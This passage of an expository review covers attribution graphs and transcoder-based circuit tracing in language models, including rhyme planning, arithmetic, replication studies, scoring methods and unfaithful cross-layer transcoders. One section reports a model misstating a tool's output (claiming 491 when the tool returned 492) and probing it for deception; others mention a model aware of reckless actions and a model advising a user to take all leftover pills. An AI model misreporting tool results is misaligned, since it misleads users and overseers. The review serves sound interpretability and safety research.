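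The same model did meet the criteria on some programming tasks, but it improvised on other, similar ones. In one task where it met them, it had to sort pairs by their second element. When it wrote a comma, a feature for the "1" that would later select that element was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

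Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count something as a plan only if it causes the later word and also shapes the words before it to fit. In one simple test, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" and needs "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

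Their graphs contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant", which activated features that promote the right article. Switching off the planning features made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five corrected many failures, even in the 4B and 8B models, which often chose the wrong article. To test whether an "accountant" feature only raises the logit of "an" directly, the researchers repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen. The effects were much weaker, so the planning features also worked through intermediate features, as the graphs indicated.

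The same models planned much less in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and activated features for another rhyme. The 14B model then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The rhyme features thus influenced the last word. To test whether they also shaped the rest of the line, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without the intervention, then had the model complete them with the intervention still in place. The model was about equally likely to complete either line with the new rhyme, so the words before the last one were no better suited to that rhyme in the altered line than in the original.

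The graphs suggest a simpler procedure. When the second line is nearly finished, "near end of line" features make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound needed for the rhyme.

Maar and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about planning from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models rather than using attribution graphs. They averaged a model's activity over lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single token. When they steered Gemma-2 9B towards words like "light", it replaced "Soaring above where true joy will sing" with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", changing the line well before the rhyme.

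They also tested whether a finished line leads up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in that word. Even without the first line, all the models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen may have found less planning because they kept the intervention in place during their test. It may have been strong enough to produce the new rhyme after almost any line.

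The studies' results are more consistent for the line break. In Maar and colleagues' experiments, steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that finding a rhyme in a model's activity is not enough to establish that the model uses it. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the rhyme word from the activity at the line break, and found clear information about the rhyme there in the largest models of all three families they tested. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3 27B, this switched 63% of the lines to the other rhyme at the most effective layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it switched almost none, and the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line.

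The Gemma figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, so its 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the line break. Replacing what these heads carried changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activity at the line break.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95". The graph shows two calculations running in parallel:

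- One estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Features later in the model combine the two results to produce 95.

When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened and the size path stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. Suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate sizes weakened the size path and did not affect the last-digit path.

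The experiments support two separate paths, but they don't precisely explain which wrong digit will appear. Using the remaining 9 twice would account for the 8 in 98, since 9 + 9 is 18. But if the model worked that way, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 is 12. The model answered 91.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect an intermediate step such as "6 plus 9". If one part of the input represents the first number $a$ and another part the second number $b$, a feature's pre-activation is the sum

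$$h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

where $u(a)$ and $v(b)$ are the contributions of the two numbers and $c$ is a constant. It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. This is because the feature's inputs for the first two pairs have the same total as its inputs for the other two, so if both of the first exceed its threshold, at least one of the others must too. No single feature can therefore detect exactly the pairs that add up to 5 directly from the two numbers. The model needs a step in between, although this argument does not show that it uses the particular features that the transcoder found.

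When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got its answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the shorter prompt, so Haiku's description did not match the mechanism inferred from the graphs and interventions.

The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence for the label, because the researchers derived it from simple sums and it still predicted the effect of an intervention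 in a very different text.

### A replication with a known answer

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, applied the method to a task that other researchers had already partly explained. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien investigated how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found neurons that promote two-digit numbers greater than the last two digits of the starting year and suppress smaller ones.

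Goodfire trained its own cross-layer transcoder, with about 590,000 features, and wrote its own code to build the graphs. The graph for the 1711 prompt contained several features suited to the task. In ordinary text, one was most active just before the latest year in a series of dates, including a date in Roman numerals. Another also responded to prices, percentages and measurements. The method found relevant parts of the model without the long series of experiments used in the original study.

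The details matched less well. To see what each feature does, Goodfire ran the sentence with about 100 different starting years and calculated how much the feature contributed to the logit of each possible final year. Several of the results were unexpected:

- The feature most active before the latest date promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. It could promote 62 even when the war had begun in 1790.
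- One feature contributed only when the starting year was 1711, which looks more like a memorised case than a general comparison.
- A fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.
- Another promoted even numbers after odd starting years. In ordinary text it was most active before the second half of a contrast, such as "pros and cons".

A feature's text examples and its calculated effects sometimes support different labels. The feature for the latest date looks like a detector of greater numbers in its examples, but its calculated effect hardly depends on the number it should be compared with. Goodfire suggests that the calculation misses how features work together, and that features chosen from a single prompt may include some that matter little to the task in general. Goodfire didn't test these features with interventions, so the differences could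 come from the transcoder, from the way it measured the effects, or from something about GPT-2 that the earlier study missed.

### When a model misreported a tool's result

Anthropic has also used an attribution graph to investigate suspicious behaviour before releasing a model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, reports that the model sometimes misrepresented a tool's output. In one test, the model called a tool to solve a mathematics problem. The tool returned 492, but the model claimed that it had returned 491, the correct answer. An initial analysis found active features related to deception and software bugs, so the researchers considered whether the model was trying to deceive the user.

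From the graph, Anthropic concluded that the model reported 491 because it drew on its own earlier calculation, not because it intended to deceive. When the model produced the number, it attended to two places in the earlier text. The tool's output contributed a feature for a number ending in 92. The user's description of the problem contributed a feature for a number ending in 91, because the model had already worked out the answer there before it called the tool. This second feature had more influence on the output.

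The deception features were active on tokens after "491". Because attention cannot use later tokens, activity on them could not have caused the model to choose the number. That activity could still indicate how the model represented its statement after making it. The graph for "491" ends with that token, so Anthropic used two other methods to investigate what came next.

One was an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe in words the internal activity at a given token. For the token after "491", its description included "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." In the other method, the model predicted what the user would write next. In some predictions, the user questioned the answer, as in "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

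Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model recognised its report as false after making it, but neither method proves that. An activation oracle generates text, which can be wrong. The predicted question may show only that the model could compare 491 with the 492 earlier in the conversation, not that it had done so when it made the claim.

The graph also doesn't explain why the model falsely said that the tool had returned 491, because it covers only the choice of 491 over 492. The model could have used the same earlier calculation to answer honestly that the tool appeared to be wrong. To explain why it didn't, researchers would have to attribute other tokens, such as those that introduced the number as the tool's result.

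The lack of a deception feature in the graph also doesn't rule out an intention to deceive, because the features could have missed the activity that represents it. The graph's features came from weakly causal crosscoders, a different kind of network from the transcoder used for Haiku, so measurements of how well that transcoder worked don't apply to this graph.

Anthropic reports no intervention for this case. A direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature on the user's description and check whether the model then reported 492. Without such a test, the evidence for this account is weaker than for the Texas step in the Dallas example. Outsiders can't run the test because the model is closed, and Anthropic, which drew the reassuring conclusion, also sells the model.

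Anthropic has continued to examine the internals of later models for its safety reports. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists features from a sparse autoencoder among its tools. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. This finding concerns what the model represents during an action. Researchers would need to trace the representation's effects or intervene on it to learn whether it influenced the action.

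## How much of the computation does an attribution graph leave out, and on how many prompts does it help?

Lindsey and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they had tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They say the share is difficult to quantify, and they don't report how many prompts they tried or what criterion they used for satisfying insight. They also built the method, picked the prompts and judged the graphs themselves. This could bias the figure in either direction, because they may have favoured prompts that looked easy to trace or behaviours that puzzled them. The estimate reflects one team's experience with one model, and the rate could be quite different for someone else's prompts.

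On the quarter of prompts where attribution graphs help, they still explain only part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues write that the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of those in the model, and Anthropic adds that this is true even for short, simple prompts.

Some later counts are narrower. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) built graphs for 100 prompts like the Dallas one, using Gemma-2 2B. In 97 of them, their software found a group of features for the intermediate step, such as Texas. But researchers already knew that this kind of prompt gives readable graphs, so 97% is not an updated success rate for prompts in general.

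Patel and colleagues also built graphs for 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages. A language model rated how interesting each graph was and helped select ten for the researchers to examine. They found two of the ten interesting. In one, the model being studied continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The two cases don't give a success rate either, because the researchers did not review the other 990 graphs by hand.

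### Scoring what is missing

The local replacement model always gives the same output as the original model, because error nodes supply whatever the transcoder does not reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores, completeness and replacement, to measure how much the error nodes contribute.

Take an invented graph with one token, one feature, two error nodes and one logit:

| Edge | Size | Share of the receiving node's input |
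|---|---|---|
| Feature to logit | 3 | 0.75 |
| First error node to logit | 1 | 0.25 |
| Token to feature | 2 | 0.5 |
| Second error node to feature | 2 | 0.5 |

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens. Here the only path from the tokens to the output runs through the feature, so the score is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The remaining 0.625 starts at the error nodes, with 0.25 reaching the output directly and 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 passing through the feature.

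The completeness score considers only the direct inputs of each node. It takes the share that comes from features or tokens and averages it over the nodes, weighted by their influence on the output. The logit has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.75, so the score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.75} \approx 0.64$$

Completeness gives partial credit, counting a feature's whole contribution to the logit as explained even when half of the feature's own input comes from an error node. The replacement score counts only influence that traces back to the input tokens without passing through an error node, so it falls quickly as paths get longer. If a fifth of every node's input came from errors, 64% of the influence would trace back to the tokens over two steps and 41% over four.

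For one example prompt, the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, which makes paths longer, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged scores over many prompts and found that switching to cross-layer transcoders improved them more than any other change to the method.

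Reconstruction error measures how far the transcoder's estimates are from the real MLP outputs, averaged over layers. With the largest transcoders, it was about 11.5% for the 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Haiku, the source of the best-known graphs. The replacement model's most likely token matched the original model's 50% of the time. This result is for the 18-layer model only, and it would probably have been higher if the test had included easy tokens.

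Pruning removes more of the computation. If we count the removed nodes as errors, the default pruning generally lowers completeness by about 20%. For the "International Advanced Security Group" prompt, completeness was 0.87 with the lightest pruning, 0.70 with the default and 0.58 with the heaviest.

The simplified diagrams in publications leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure how much of the behaviour their diagrams account for. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) give scores for one comparable case, a hand-labelled graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma-2 2B. The graph groups 21 features under five labels. It has a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30, which means that less than a third of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through the labelled features.

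### Why the model attended to one word and not another

Neither score reflects the attention patterns, which the graph takes unchanged from the original run, so a graph can have few error nodes and still miss the step that decided the answer.

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" and to the logit. It shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the name was already in the text, but not why attention copied that word instead of another.

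The same problem occurs with a multiple-choice question that asks when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the graph leads back to the letter "B" in the prompt and to features active just after it. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this gap made their graphs essentially useless.

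Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a remedy. For every pair of positions, an attention head computes a score from the state $x_q$ at the position that receives information (the query) and the state $x_k$ at the position that supplies it (the key):

$$s = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ is fixed for each head, apart from adjustments that some models make for word order. A softmax over the scores for all key positions then gives the attention pattern. If a sparse autoencoder writes each state as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

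$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms for constants and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of feature $i$ at the query and feature $j$ at the key, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature at the second "Aunt" has an activation of 2, a feature for aunts' names at "Sally" has an activation of 3, and the bracketed term is 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score for attending to "Sally". It adds nothing to the score for a word without the aunts' names feature.

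Researchers also need to know which heads carried information along an edge. This is hard in a graph built from transcoders, because one edge can span many layers. With 16 heads per layer, information can pass through any one head or skip them all at each layer, which allows about 1.4 million routes over five layers, even ignoring the positions in between. Kamath and colleagues therefore train an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. Information then passes through at most one head per edge, and each head's contribution is a separate term.

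However, the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt at hand. Kamath and colleagues tried two alternatives without this drawback, but reconstruction errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, their method reveals two stages:

1. At the first mention, some heads copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally". Their scores come mainly from first-name features at "Sally" pairing with features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the word before. "Sally" then has an active feature for the name of an aunt or uncle.
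2. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test the second stage, the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of the relevant heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, perhaps because other heads start attending to "Sally" when the first ones stop. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to change less than half as many heads.

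In the multiple-choice question, the heads that retrieve "B" attend to positions where a "correct answer" feature is active. They tend to do this somewhat in any text, and more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. When the researchers weakened the feature on option B and strengthened it on A or C, the model's answer changed. The graph traces the "correct answer" feature partly to features for 1945 as the end of the war, the step missing from the original graph.

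In another original graph, features for "small" led to features for "large" when Haiku named the opposite of the French word "petit". Kamath and colleagues traced this step to a limited set of attention heads whose scores depend on features for opposites. When they suppressed those features, the model produced synonyms of "petit", such as "faible".

Explanations of attention remain incomplete. The softmax makes attention to one word depend on the scores of the others, so the model may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered those scores. The method calculates such negative effects, but researchers still have to find the important ones by hand. With 100 active features at each of two positions, a single head also has 10,000 feature pairs to examine. The analysis of "Aunt Sally" ignores word order, which would matter in a text with two aunts.

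### Error nodes on unusual prompts

In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the prompt asks for malware that searches for passwords, with scrambled letters and capitals to disguise the request, and Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace the features behind the refusal to anything in the request.

They are not surprised, because the prompt is unlike the text they trained the transcoder on. But strange prompts are often the ones an auditor most wants to understand. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation in some cases, so finding no problem should reassure people only slightly.

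A larger transcoder leaves less of the computation to the error nodes, though each increase in size helps less than the one before. Its features also tend to be narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became less general as the transcoder grew. A smaller transcoder might have a general "say during" feature but would capture less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expect researchers to need a different kind of dictionary, one with both general and specific features.

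Narrow features also make graphs harder to compare. If two prompts activate different "say during" features, their graphs may have no node in common for that step, even if the model handles both prompts the same way.

### Features that are missing because they were suppressed

An attribution graph includes only features that were active, but a model may give an answer because some feature was inactive. For example, Haiku by default activates "can't answer" features when asked a question. It can answer a question about Michael Jordan because features for familiar names suppress them.

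Suppose the default input to a "can't answer" feature is 3 and the features for a familiar name contribute −4. The total is −1, so the feature's activation is zero and it does not appear in the graph. The graph shows the path from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball" but not why the model attempted an answer. If the model had instead invented an answer about someone it knew little about, that missing reason would be the most important part of the explanation.

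Researchers who suspect that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph and see what suppressed it, but it is hard to choose that feature from tens of millions of inactive ones. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about known people with prompts about invented ones, such as "Michael Batkin", and examined features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin, so researchers can find them this way.

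This works only if someone thinks of a useful contrast. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest a more automatic search. It would switch off active features one at a time and list any inactive features that become active. In the example above, removing the −4 would raise the total to 3 and could activate the "can't answer" feature.

### Reading time and automated labels

A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, an experienced reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. Testing by intervention can take longer. At that pace, nobody can read graphs for thousands of prompts, so several groups have tried to automate labelling and grouping features.

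Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, measures how active each feature is on a few related prompts. For the Dallas prompt, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". Fixed rules then assign each feature a role and a name, and group the features that share both. For example, one feature was most active on "is" in the original prompt, which alone would suggest that it detects that word. On the other prompts it was most active on various small words, such as "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so the software labelled it "say capital".

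On the Dallas prompt, the software put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. Its graph had a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the hand-labelled graph. The comparison favours the software because it labelled about 22 times as many features, and adding features to a graph tends to raise both scores.

Interventions provide a fairer test, and in them the automatic groups worked about as well as the hand-labelled ones. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the 49 states other than Texas, suppressed the features for each state and its capital, and activated those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model switched to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic groups, for 38 with the hand-labelled groups for the Dallas prompt, and for none with random features.

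Swaps succeeded for 72.8% of pairs of states and 77.8% of pairs of book characters, but for only 41.7% of products and 18.9% of paintings. A pair counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups and strengths worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often. A failure could come from the labels, the graph or the transcoder.

*ADAG* automates the process for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Most labels rely on the words around the point where a neuron is active, but the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. *ADAG* therefore calculates which words anywhere in the prompt activated each neuron and which outputs the neuron raised or lowered. For two neurons with similarities $r$ for inputs and $s$ for outputs, it sets negative values to zero and combines the rest as

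$$\frac{2rs}{r+s}$$

If both neurons respond to "Dallas" but have opposite effects on "Austin", $s$ becomes zero and so does the combined similarity. This makes the software unlikely to group a neuron that promotes the answer with one that suppresses it. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

A language model then describes each group, and a second model uses the description to predict the group's inputs and effects. For eight groups that researchers had defined by hand, predictions based on the language model's descriptions had an average correlation with the real values of 0.774 for inputs and 0.812 for effects on the output. With a human expert's descriptions, the correlations were 0.779 and 0.648. The language model had an advantage because the test used the best of its 20 attempts.

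*ADAG* also labelled graphs for a case that researchers had not worked out by hand. When a hurried user wrote that they had five leftover pills, Llama sometimes recommended taking them all at once. The researchers traced about 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. One group, which responded to the word "pills", seemed to steer the model towards safe advice. When the researchers switched it off, the share of harmful answers rose from 28% to 88%. Another group responded to "ridiculous", the user's word for the model's earlier advice, and doubling its activity raised the share of harmful answers to 90%. Both changes also made more answers incoherent, especially the first, which raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%.

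Patel and colleagues use a simpler procedure, in which GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about 3–6 cents for a graph of 80 nodes and 61 cents for one of 585. Interventions also supported the groups for the intermediate step in the capital-city prompts, since suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely and doubling their activity made it more likely.

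The researchers compared their automatic groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. They gave a language model the description of a group and asked which of ten features belonged to it. The model chose correctly 80.8% of the time for automatic groups similar in size to the human-made ones, and 66.6% for the human-made groups. This test may favour the automatic groups, because the software formed them from the same kind of feature descriptions that the test uses. The two kinds of group scored almost the same when the model had to pick out matching text examples instead.

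Patel and colleagues then tried about 200 addition problems, for which earlier research had found separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups that their software formed had names that described a step in the arithmetic. Most were named after a digit or symbol in the prompt, or after the act of producing a number. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the language model matched features to groups 87% of the time. The scores therefore measure whether the features in a group belong together, not whether the labels explain the answer. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a network does not necessarily use a feature that people can describe well.

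## Does the graph describe the model or only its replacement?

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which could reach the same output as the original model by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the steps of the two models agree. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, compares the problem to sorting a list. Many algorithms produce the same sorted list, so nobody can tell from the result which one a computer used.

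A transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs while lacking features for one of the model's circuits. Researchers still sometimes treat matching outputs as enough to show that the replacement works the same way as the original. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. It concludes that transcoder quality cannot explain why one kind of circuit was missing at that size.

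The local replacement model's output exactly matches the original model's on the prompt being explained because researchers add the transcoder's errors back in, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near a single point of a function. For example, the line $2x - 1$ touches the curve $x^2$ at $x = 1$, where both equal 1, but at $x = 2$ the line gives 3 and the curve gives 4. To test whether the models work in the same way, researchers have to change something inside both and compare the effects.

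### Changing both models and comparing the effects

Ameisen and colleagues first tested how well graphs predict the effect of one feature on another. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the original model and measured how much the activations of later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence between the same pairs of features in the graph, summed over all paths. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs predict fairly well which features will respond most. But influence has no sign, so this test doesn't measure whether the graphs predict the direction of the change.

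Constrained patching guarantees part of the agreement between predicted and measured effects, because it overwrites the MLP outputs over a range of layers. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a target that reads from the last layer in that range. If the feature is switched off, the predicted drop in the target's pre-activation is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The measured drop comes from the same multiplication, so it is also 2, whatever the model's own MLP layers would have done.

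In the test with the 0.72 correlation, the range covered the feature's own layer and the next two. The correlation therefore combines nearby pairs, for which much of the agreement is built in, with distant pairs, for which the effect must pass through MLP layers that the researchers left free to respond. A separate correlation for the distant pairs would be better evidence of mechanistic faithfulness.

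A second test avoids this problem. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside the original model and the local replacement model, then ran both forward. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two effects of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so after one layer the effects seem to differ more in direction than in size.

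The errors compound over later layers. The directions diverge gradually, while the sizes can become badly wrong, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the sizes go wrong because the local replacement model freezes the normalisation step, which would otherwise rescale the activity. They conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level, but that predictions are much worse many layers ahead than a few layers ahead. They also froze the attention patterns in both models, so the test cannot detect differences that arise through attention.

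*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses the Dallas example to point out a further limit. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the original model's answer, but the features came from the transcoder. The experiment shows that the model responds to those feature directions as predicted, but it doesn't show that the model's own computation divides into the same units.

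### A transcoder that memorises what the model computes

Olah built an example in which the correct mechanism is known. A layer receives a list of numbers and returns their absolute values:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A faithful transcoder has two features for each number, one for positive values and one for negative. Transcoders trained on random lists learned this solution easily.

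Olah then made one list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. The faithful solution needs three active features for this list, but a single feature can produce the same output:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^{\top} x - b)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the product $p^{\top} x$ is 3 for the list $p$, so the feature's activation is 1 and it outputs $p$, the correct answer. Because training rewards having few active features, the transcoder learned a feature of this kind even when $p$ made up only 5% of the data. Its ordinary features shifted so that they no longer responded to $p$. The original layer doesn't treat $p$ specially, so an explanation based on the transcoder would wrongly attribute memorisation to that layer.

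A slightly different input reveals the difference. If the first number is 0.9 instead of 1, the layer returns (0.9, 1, 1, 0, …). The memorised feature has an activation of 0.9 and returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, …). The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each input, shows why. For the first three numbers, it is

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{memorised}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

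In the layer, each output depends only on its own input. In the memorised feature, it depends on all three.

More repetition and a stronger sparsity penalty both made such features more likely. Language models do memorise some texts, so a feature for a single passage can be faithful to the model. Olah describes the results as very preliminary, but the example shows that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee the right mechanism.

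### Two steps rebuilt as one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, describes a failure specific to CLTs. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer computes

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

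and the second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. If they match, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. In the same way, $g$ and $h$ depend on $c$ and $d$. The four results add up to 2 only when both pairs differ, so $i$ is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features read $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output, like a lookup table. One feature that would do this is $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, which is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. The trained CLT had one feature for each of the four inputs that make the statement true, and four more that respond when one of the pairs matches.

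A graph built from this CLT would show the answer being computed directly from the inputs. In the actual network, the second layer relies on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and if its connection to them is cut, the network can no longer produce the answer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network recovered both steps.

The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because it increases only slightly when an active feature writes to additional layers. In Anthropic's version, the penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one long vector. If a feature writes to $N$ layers with a vector of length 1 each, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{N}$. A feature that writes to 16 layers therefore has length 4, while 16 features that each write to one layer have a total length of 16. The tanh in the penalty makes the single feature's penalty even smaller relative to that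 of the 16 features. A lookup table may need many more features in total, but the penalty applies only to those active on a given input.

### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

The same researchers looked for signs of this shortcut in real language models, where nobody knows the true circuit. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. They also compared graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B. Nearly all the positive contributions to the top logit came from features in the first two layers with the CLT, but built up steadily with depth with per-layer transcoders.

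A CLT would produce both patterns if it skipped steps, but also if it worked as intended by replacing a chain of repeated features with a single early one. The researchers therefore call this evidence indirect.

The graphs also differ in how they explain Gemma 2 2B's recitation of the MIT licence, a standard software licence that the model has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with features that promote forms of the word "sell". In the CLT graph, the "sell" features connect mainly to early features that respond to particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. The first graph suggests that the model uses general grammar even when it recites a memorised text, while the second suggests that it only retrieves the memorised word.

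To test whether the verb features were specific to the licence, the researchers generated 20 other prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of these prompts and in none of 20 control prompts. Moderately suppressing the features changed "sell" to "selling", and in an invented licence it shifted the prediction towards words such as "publishing" and "printing". The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph, but they cannot say which graph is right, because the per-layer transcoders may have introduced steps that the model does not use on this prompt.

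Ameisen and colleagues noticed a similar difference between their graphs for the Copenhagen prompt. In the graph built with per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features activate one another in turn, which they don't do in the CLT graph.

If CLT training favours leaving steps out, a graph with no intermediate step is only weak evidence that the model memorised its answer. Such a bias would cast less doubt on a step that appears in the graph and that researchers have tested by intervention, such as Texas in the Dallas example.

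In an online discussion, one reader asked for inputs on which the CLT and the XOR network give different outputs, and suggested trying numbers other than 1 and −1. A simple lookup table can differ from the network on such inputs. With $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the network gives $i = 1$, but four features like the one above, one for each true combination, all give 0.

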